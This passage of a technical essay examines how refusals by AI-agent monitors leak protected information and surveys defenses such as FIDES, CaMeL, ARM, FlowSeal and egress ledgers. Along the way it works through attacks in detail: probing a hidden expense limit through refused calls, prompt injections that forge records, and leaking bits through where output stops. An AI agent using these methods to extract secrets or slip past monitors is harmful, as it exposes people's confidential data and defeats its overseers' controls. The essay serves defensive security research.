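Database researchers disagreed about whether this was acceptable. Sandhu and Jajodia (1991), in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets*, report that some critics considered polyinstantiation fundamentally incompatible with data integrity. Sandhu and Jajodia had argued in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity* (1990) that a database can have several versions and still be truthful if its designers are disciplined. In the office, a truthful low entry might read "This system does not show disciplinary information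 at your level". Because every colleague would have the same entry, it would reveal nothing about any of them, but it would be no more useful to the agent than a refusal.

A cover story is a deliberately misleading low version that explains something low users can see. Under the rules in Sandhu and Jajodia's *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, a field has only one version unless a user explicitly asks for another, so the database can't create false versions on its own.

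Cover stories can also reveal a secret. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US government paper, warns that a user may have enough data to work out what the story is protecting. Suppose the low calendar shows the colleague at a training course during the hearing, but the colleague isn't on the list of participants. The contradiction suggests that something is being hidden. An agent can compare a calendar with hundreds of other documents in minutes, so it may notice contradictions that most people would miss.

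### Slowing the channel down

If a difference has to remain, a developer can limit how much it reveals or how quickly. Replacing detailed reasons with a fixed message reduces the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. But this wouldn't protect the expense limit, which an agent can find in ten calls just by seeing whether each one is allowed or refused.

The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls. A rate limit slows an attack but doesn't reduce the total amount the agent can learn. To reduce that total, a company needs to cap the number of checks for as long as the secret stays the same. If all its agents together could make three expense checks a month, and it chose a new limit at random each month, they could learn at most three of the ten bits about any one limit. A real company would probably adjust the old limit by a few dollars, so most of what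 the agents had learned would still apply. Employees with honest claims would also run into the cap. No cap can protect the disciplinary record, because the first lookup reveals whether it exists.

Another option is to delay only the refusals. The guide describes this method for resource-exhaustion channels, where errors are rare in normal work, so honest programs lose little time. It recommends adjustable delays, because administrators need to see how much the delays slow the system and may have to change them for faster hardware.

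It can be hard to decide where to put the delays. In UNIX, `creat`, which creates files, returns the same error whichever of two tables is full, so the outermost layer of code can't determine which channel a program is using or how long the delay should be. A delay deeper in the system covers every operation that uses the shared code, but it has to be long enough for the fastest channel, so it slows some operations more than necessary.

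Refusals may be more common for agents. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks what software-engineering agents' tools do inside the operating system, wrongly denied something during 3.42% of harmless tool calls. If each refusal added a minute, an agent making 100 harmless calls would lose more than three minutes on average. At the 0.4% error rate of Claude Code's monitor, it would lose about 24 seconds.

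An agent can also plan around the delay. At five seconds per call, the halving attack on the expense limit normally takes 50 seconds. An extra minute for each refusal raises this to as much as

10 × 5 + 10 × 60 = 650 seconds.

But the strategy that needs at most 45 calls and two refusals would take no more than

45 × 5 + 2 × 60 = 345 seconds,

or just under six minutes. The agent still learns the exact limit.

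### Adding noise

Designers of multilevel systems could add noise by running spurious processes, extra programs that alter the shared variable at random. The largest reduction the guide gives for such interference is about 75%, which would still leave the inode-table channel at about 12 bits per second, above the recommended maximum of 1. Spurious processes also slow the whole system.

"Fuzzy time" makes timing channels noisy by giving programs a clock that runs irregularly compared with real time. On a VAX computer, it reduced performance by only 5% to 6%. A developer could blur or remove the timestamps in an agent's tool results, but an outsider could still time the agent's replies with another clock.

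Random identifiers add even less overhead, almost none. Numbering new processes at random instead of in order can make the channel that depends on consecutive numbers negligible. The same approach suits ticket systems.

### Acknowledgments and the Pump

Multilevel systems allow low to send messages to high, but low needs to know whether a message arrived. An acknowledgment passes information from high to low, so it can become a covert channel. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the problems that arise without one. If low writes into high's memory without getting an answer, it can't find out about errors and resend the message. If high instead reads messages from low's memory, low doesn't know when it can safely delete them. Ordinary acknowledgments solve both, but a Trojan horse on the high side can signal to low by varying their timing.

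Suppose the fastest acknowledgment takes time T. High can send a 0 by acknowledging after T and a 1 by acknowledging after 2T. As in the earlier example with one- and two-second signals, the capacity is about 0.69/T bits per second. If high can also use delays of 3T, 4T and so on, the capacity rises towards 1/T.

Kang and Moskowitz's Pump is a trusted device with a buffer that holds up to *n* messages. It acknowledges each message once it has stored it, without waiting for high to receive it. High can still affect the timing by letting the buffer fill up, because low then has to wait for space. To make this less likely, the Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgment and adjusts the average delay to how quickly high has recently been accepting messages, so that low sends at about the speed at which high receives.

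The random delay comes from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delay had a maximum, high could wait longer than that and send a signal without noise.

Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at

1/(nT) bits per second,

which is 1/n of the limit for ordinary acknowledgments. If T is 10 milliseconds, for example, ordinary acknowledgments could carry up to 100 bits per second, and a Pump with room for 100 messages would reduce this to 1. Honest programs lose almost no speed, because low couldn't usefully send faster than high receives anyway. The bound is not a complete proof. Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways to attack the Pump, and for one of them they argued only qualitatively that the bound should hold.

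A company could place a similar buffer, a gateway, between its office agent and its personnel agent. If the office agent filed a complaint about a colleague, the gateway would store it and answer "accepted for delivery". The gateway could check the complaint's format itself and explain any mistakes in full, since the office agent is allowed to know the format rules. But it couldn't pass on the personnel agent's reason for rejecting a complaint, such as "this person already has an open case".

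### Agents need reasons

People who don't know why a system refused them may make it less secure. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that system administrators often grant too much access when dealing with "access denied" problems. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which the researchers attribute partly to inadequate feedback.

Agents also use trial and error. The Model Context Protocol counts "business logic errors" among the tool errors that should contain feedback the model can act on. A refused expense claim would presumably be one, so a developer following this advice might put the limit in the error message.

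According to the documentation for the protocol's software kit, the model never sees protocol errors, such as the one returned when it requests an unknown tool. But the specification allows client programs to pass these errors on to the model, so a developer can't rely on them to hide a refusal.

The rules for permissions also call for detailed refusals. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an optional part of the standard for servers that agents reach over the web, recommends that a server refusing a request list all the missing permissions at once, so that the client program doesn't have to ask repeatedly. A client acting for a user should then try to obtain them.

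This is harmless if every lookup in the personnel system requires the same permission. However, the standard lets servers work out the required permissions from a request's arguments and context. If a server required permission to read disciplinary records only when it had found one, the refusal would reveal that the record exists.

An explanation can therefore be detailed without leaking protected data if it depends only on the request and on facts the agent may know. For example, the monitor can usefully reply "Ask the personnel department for access to disciplinary records" whatever name the agent asks about.

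The policy itself may also need protection. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) presents Know, a system that tells people how they could get access without revealing confidential parts of the policy. Permissions might depend on the time of day or the temperature of a room, so people may be unable to guess why a request failed. A second policy, the meta-policy, sets out what the feedback may disclose. Know represents the access rules as a diagram of yes-or-no conditions and uses cost functions to help produce relevant suggestions.

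For the expense check, a meta-policy could permit "ask your manager to approve this claim" but not "the limit is $700". The agent could still find the limit by probing, because the meta-policy restricts the explanation without changing the decision. A missing explanation can also reveal the reason for a refusal if the system explains every other reason.

### What explanations do for attackers

Some existing defenses give little or no explanation. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails returns a fixed message written by the operator, and CaMeL, a research system, removes error text that might contain a prompt injection. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of withholding explanations and what explanations reveal. In its tests, an attacker reads every refusal and adapts the next attempt, while the agent tries to finish a legitimate task.

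In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a letter from the landlord. The rent has gone up by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. The monitor refuses the payment. If it gives no reason, the agent abandons the rent update. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker forges a second record. A better message states that the user asked to change the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn a condition they could meet with a forgery.

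Man and colleagues let a monitor and an attacker practice against each other, and turned the results into written guidelines for the monitor's decisions and messages. Two comparisons with the same agent show the effect of the message:

| Monitor | Message | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without learned guidelines | Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
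| Qwen3-32B, without learned guidelines | Explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with learned decision guidelines | Fixed | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with learned decision guidelines | Explanation following learned guidelines | 22.1% | 86.1% |

Without the guidelines, explanations helped the attacker much more than the agent, even though the monitor already had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks. With the guidelines, explanations greatly increased the number of completed tasks and did not help the attacker. The guidelines came from a single training run, so another run might produce better or worse ones.

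The tests counted harmful actions, not what the attacker learned about protected data, so an explanation could score well and still disclose a secret. In the paper's example, the message about the rent payment also includes the previous amount and part of the account number. This is fine if the agent is allowed to see the user's past payments, but not if those payments are classified as high.

### Misleading replies

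A system can also hide a refusal by pretending to cooperate. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies this for automated attacks in which one model writes the attempts and another judges which ones worked. Predictable refusals make failures easy to recognize, so the attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Soosahabi and Namsani replaced the refusals with harmless replies that look like successes. The judge then accepts many failed attempts, so the attacker can no longer trust the judge's results.

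In tests with three attack tools, 6% to 20% of attacks succeeded against ordinary blocking, and at most 2% succeeded against misleading replies. These were attempts to get harmful text from a model, and Soosahabi and Namsani did not test agents with a full set of tools. Their analysis also doesn't cover cases where an attacker can easily check the result of each attempt. For example, an agent that received a false "claim approved" might be able to look for the payment.

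*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related defense that lures attacking agents into an isolated decoy system. Its experiments did not include a defense that only blocks attacks, and the paper says they don't show that deflecting attackers works better than blocking them.

The main drawback of misleading replies is that honest users may receive them too. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study this, though they acknowledge that clear refusals are sometimes necessary. If a monitor had AgentBouncer's error rate and answered every suspicious call with a false success, an agent making 200 harmless calls would get about seven false replies. An agent that received an honest refusal could ask the employee for help or try another approach, but one that received a false "claim approved" would tell the employee that the money was on its way.

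## Can the agent's later actions be kept free of what a refusal revealed?

If a refusal has to remain informative, a company can still try to keep the information from reaching outsiders. The office agent may have learned from a refusal that a colleague has a disciplinary record, but an outsider can learn this only if it affects something the outsider can see, such as an email.

Tracking labels on returned data can stop explicit flows, in which the data itself moves from one place to another.

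In an implicit flow, a decision carries the information. Let h be a secret variable and l a public one:

`if h = 0 then l := 0 else l := 1`

Suppose a program uses an "if" to assign a public variable l one value when a secret variable h is zero and another value when it isn't. Neither assignment copies h, but l now shows whether h is zero. A refused tool call can cause a similar flow of information. The refusal returns no data to label, but the agent's choice of next call depends partly on it. An analyst can find the "if" in a program, but a language model makes its choice internally, where a monitor can't follow it.

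### Stopping after the first refusal

The simplest remedy is to end the agent's run when the monitor refuses a call. The agent then can't act on what it learned, although an outsider may notice that it stopped.

Programs whose halting depends on a secret pose the same problem. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) shows that such programs can leak more than one bit per run if they produce output as they run. Many tools that check programs for information leaks ignore halting, on the grounds that it reveals at most one bit per run. The paper's example prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number, so the last number printed is the secret. Three established tools accept such programs because the secret affects only whether another number is printed, not which number it is. In an experiment,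 a program of this kind leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. Crashing the program works as well as an endless loop.

Askarov and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of leak. If a secret can affect only where the output stops, an observer who waits for up to *t* outputs can distinguish at most t + 1 cases, and so learns at most

log₂(t + 1) bits.

A program needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs to be certain of leaking any N-bit secret. By one estimate, leaking a 50-bit credit card number would take about 18 and a half days, and leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

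The same counting applies to an agent that stops at its first refusal, as long as the allowed calls reveal nothing else. With *n* calls, the refusal can come on any one of them or not at all. Halving the range of possible expense limits no longer works well, because the first refusal ends the search. To be sure of finding the exact limit, the agent has to start at $2 and go up a dollar at a time, which can take 1,023 calls, or about 85 minutes at five seconds each. If the agent sends an outsider a harmless email after every successful check, the outsider can find the limit by counting the emails.

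| Calls | Most the agent can learn if it continues | Most it can learn if it stops at the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 10 bits (the whole limit) | 3.5 bits |
| 45 | 10 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 1,023 | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Stopping the agent after a refusal doesn't protect a one-bit secret, such as whether a disciplinary record exists. It also fails if someone can keep restarting the agent and carry the results from one session to the next.

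If an agent is stopped at its first refusal, false alarms will prevent it from finishing some harmless tasks. Assuming the errors are independent, an agent that needs 200 harmless calls would have only about a 45% chance of finishing at the 0.4% error rate of Claude Code's monitor. At AgentBouncer's 3.42%, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

### FIDES and CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks labels through an agent's work. If the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step, reads a confidential or untrusted result, its whole context takes on the result's label, and the monitor must then refuse many of its later calls. FIDES can avoid this by storing the result in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable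 to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. A developer can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", so at most one bit reaches the planner.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, requires that a low observer see the same results whenever the agent performs the same steps on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets. It doesn't cover what the observer learns from the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from it, and they leave timing outside the model. They rejected noninterference as too restrictive because, in practice, an agent could no longer write anything a low observer can see after using a tool that might have read high data.

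How a refusal is treated depends on where it comes from. If the personnel system runs the lookup and returns "forbidden", that is a tool result, so under the formal rules it takes the labels of everything the tool might have read, and FIDES can hide it in a variable. If FIDES's own policy check refuses the call, the tool never runs, so there is no result to label. The published algorithm then aborts, which keeps the leak within the limit for halting. But in the version Costa and colleagues tested, the planner receives a message about the refusal and continues, so it could keep probing.

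These policy checks use labels, which can depend on data. In the tests, for example, only an email's sender and recipients were allowed to read it. A planner that couldn't see that list could try to forward the email to a colleague, and a refusal on confidentiality grounds would show that the colleague wasn't on it. The tests counted prompt injections that achieved the attacker's goal, not inferences like this one. After a manual review, Costa and colleagues found no successful injections with the policies switched on.

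CaMeL is similar in that both systems keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). CaMeL's plan is a program, which a special Python interpreter runs while enforcing the security rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if the program fails with an exception only when a secret meets some condition, the exception leaks one bit per execution. But if the program sends messages before it fails, the result of Askarov and colleagues applies, and the point at which the messages stop can reveal more than one bit.

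*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing exceptions with an explicit result, marked "ok" or "error", and giving both branches the same timing and structure. This also turns the error into data, which an interpreter could label like any other value.

An agent can avoid the implicit flow entirely if it fixes its plan before it calls any tools. It then makes the same calls even if the monitor refuses one of them, with an error in place of the missing result. This works only for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, which the same sequence of calls can solve whatever the data contain. "Send my last three emails to Anna" is data-independent, but "create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting" isn't. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks they used, 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks were data-independent, but only about 56% of the banking tasks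 and 57% of the Slack messaging tasks were.

### Recording denied actions in ARM

Chinaei designed ARM specifically to counter causality laundering, in which an agent passes on what it inferred from a denial. ARM keeps a graph of the session, with nodes for tool calls, returned data, individual fields in that data, and denied actions. Most edges show how data moved, for example which call produced an item and which later call used it. A *counterfactual edge* instead connects a denied action to the next tool call, which the agent might not have made, or might have made differently, without the denial. ARM adds this edge automatically because it has no access to the model's reasons.

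For each new call, ARM does the following:

1. It adds a node for the call and links it to the data the call uses.
2. If the preceding call was denied, it adds a counterfactual edge from that denial to the new call.
3. It checks the call against fixed limits such as protected file paths, then the graph, then constraints derived from the tool's input format, and finally the operator's own rules.
4. If any check fails, it refuses the call and adds a denied-action node.

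The graph check fails if some data in the call's history comes from a source below the required level of trust, or if a path to the call contains a counterfactual edge. The second condition catches information from a refusal. In Chinaei's main example, ARM refuses to let the agent read the password file, and then also refuses the email that claims the file exists.

Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler monitor that checks only whether the values in a call appeared earlier in the session. Each of the three scripted scenarios tested a different part of the graph, and only the password-file scenario involved a refusal. In the second, the agent ran an untrusted email through a formatting tool before sending it on, and the third used a contact record with a trusted name and an untrusted address. ARM blocked all three attacks, which the simpler monitor missed. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond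 per call.

The scenarios show that the rules catch the patterns they describe. But the scenarios didn't involve a language model, and Chinaei didn't measure how often ARM would refuse harmless calls. That rate matters because the rule applies to whatever call comes after a denial. An agent that requests the wrong file and then the right one would be blocked both times.

### What happens after ARM's own refusal

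Taken literally, ARM's algorithm refuses every call after the first refusal. When ARM blocks the email in the main example, it records the denial as another denied-action node. The next call gets a counterfactual edge from that node, so ARM refuses it too, and the same happens to every later call in the session.

Chinaei probably didn't intend this. The paper says that ARM can miss delayed chains, in which the agent transforms what it learned over several steps before sending it out. Under the literal reading, such a chain could never get past its first step. ARM might instead leave its own follow-on refusals out of the graph, or apply the counterfactual rule only to sinks. Suppose an agent is denied a file, then uses a calculator, and then sends an email that doesn't use the calculator's output:

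| Call | Every refusal recorded | Follow-on refusals not recorded | Rule applied only to sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the protected file | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Use the calculator | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Send the email | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The scripted test can't show which version is correct, because it ends with the first call after the denial. Under either of the milder versions, an attacker could get the email through by telling the agent to make one throwaway call first. The literal version prevents this, but it has the same drawbacks as stopping the agent after its first refused call.

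An outsider can also learn something from ARM's refusals. Suppose the operator's rules include the confidential expense limit, and an attacker uses a prompt injection to make the agent claim $700 and then send the attacker a greeting, whether or not ARM allows the claim. Without ARM's counterfactual rule, the greeting always arrives and reveals nothing. With the rule, ARM blocks the greeting if it refused the claim, so the attacker can infer from a missing greeting that the limit is below $700. The agent learns nothing new when the greeting is refused, because it could have predicted that refusal.

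To prevent this, a monitor has to treat both outcomes of the expense check alike, for example by blocking emails to outsiders after every check. This is close to the restriction that Costa and colleagues considered too severe. A company could make the restriction more bearable by running expense checks in a separate session that can't contact outsiders.

AgentSentry and CausalArmor, two defenses that Chinaei discusses, test whether a suspicious piece of text caused an action by removing the text and checking what changes. A monitor could do something similar for refusals. It would have the model choose its next call twice, once after "allowed" and once after "refused", and let the call through only if the two versions match. The monitor would make the same comparison whichever response was real, so blocking a mismatch wouldn't reveal the response. However, this needs extra model calls, and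 a model that picks its words partly at random may produce different calls by chance.

### Labelling sessions and checking messages

Samos, a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, labels the whole session instead of individual pieces of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) applies Samos to an attack on the code-sharing service GitHub. An agent reads a public message containing a prompt injection that tells it to copy private information into a public repository. Samos refuses to let the agent read a private repository from this public session.

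To do this, the gateway has to know which repositories are private. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report each repository's label or providing separate tools for public and private files. The choice affects what a refusal reveals, although the thesis doesn't discuss this. The agent can predict the refusal from the tool's name if the tools are separate, but with a single tool, the refusal shows that the repository is private, which the agent may not have known.

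*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which checks the content of outgoing messages. The paper also presents an attack in which an agent leaks information by leaving text in place. The attacker fills a shared document with true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false ones, so the attacker knows that the rest are true.

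FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When the recipient is neither trusted nor blacklisted, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could leak information. FlowSeal then adds advice to a refusal, such as how to ask the data's owner for consent. In tests by Shim and colleagues, at most 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defenses.

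Unlike ARM, FlowSeal can work without information about how the agent learned something. If the office agent inferred from a refusal that a colleague had a disciplinary record and tried to tell an outsider, the checker could detect the fact by comparing the message with the record. But its decision would depend on that record, so a block can confirm the fact, as with the guards in Suto's poster. In Shim and colleagues' setting, the agent learns nothing new from a block because it is already allowed to read the records. For the office agent, the checker would be another source of refusals that reveal information.

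### Limiting what goes out

A monitor can also limit how much information leaves through each sink. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a ledger that gives each sink an allowance of hidden bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how many bits a message could conceal and subtracts them from the allowance. For example, it counts up to six bits for each character of base64, a common way of writing data as text. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. With an allowance of one bit a minute, a 64-bit encryption key would take about an hour to leak.

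This works better against large secrets in unusual encodings than against facts inferred from refusals. "The limit is $700" is a short, ordinary sentence, so the scanner would probably count it as very little information. Whether a disciplinary record exists is only one bit, and the paper accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. If the agent is allowed to send one email an hour, it can leak another bit each hour in the same way.

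The monitor can release messages at a fixed pace so that their timing reveals nothing. It can also send filler messages when the agent has none to send, although this doesn't work if the recipient can tell filler from real messages. Pacing delays legitimate messages, and filler is off by default because it is intrusive.

The ledger can create a new covert channel. If the personnel agent and the office agent write to the same destination, they share its allowance and can signal through it, as they could with the translation service. The company would again need a separate allowance for each security level.

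### Auditing

Auditing doesn't stop a leak, but it may deter people from causing one and help a company respond. The National Computer Security Center guide lists it as the third way to handle a known covert channel, after eliminating the channel and limiting it. The Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit these channels, not that anyone do so, which somewhat weakens the deterrent, according to the guide.

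According to the guide, covert and innocent use are hard to tell apart because they involve the same operations. An operation may alter a variable or only view it, depending on its arguments and the state of the system, and several channels may share that operation. A log that records only the operation and whether it succeeded is therefore often not enough to tell which channel a program was using, or whether it was sending or receiving. Errors are easier to interpret if each one identifies a particular variable. But a program can also learn from successful calls, so the log has to record the variables involved in those as well.

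Users can exploit these gaps to avoid detection by spreading a message over several channels. The use of each channel can then look like a constant string of 0s or 1s, which an auditor would dismiss as noise. Users can also encrypt the message first, so an auditor who detects the channel still can't read what leaked.

Agents' logs have similar problems. An agent that claims $900, then $600, then $750 may be searching for the expense limit, or it may be trying to get an honest claim approved. A log of refusals alone would omit the successful $600 claim. ARM's log avoids this omission because it records the arguments and outcome of every call. It also links the entries cryptographically, so changing one invalidates those after it.

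For a stored secret, an auditor can often calculate exactly what an agent could have learned, because there is no sender who might have encrypted it. If the highest successful claim was $600 and the lowest refused claim was $640, only 40 limits remain possible. The agent has therefore learned

10 − log₂ 40 ≈ 4.7 bits.

If the calculation covers every session and agent that shares results, the company can choose a new limit before too few possibilities remain.
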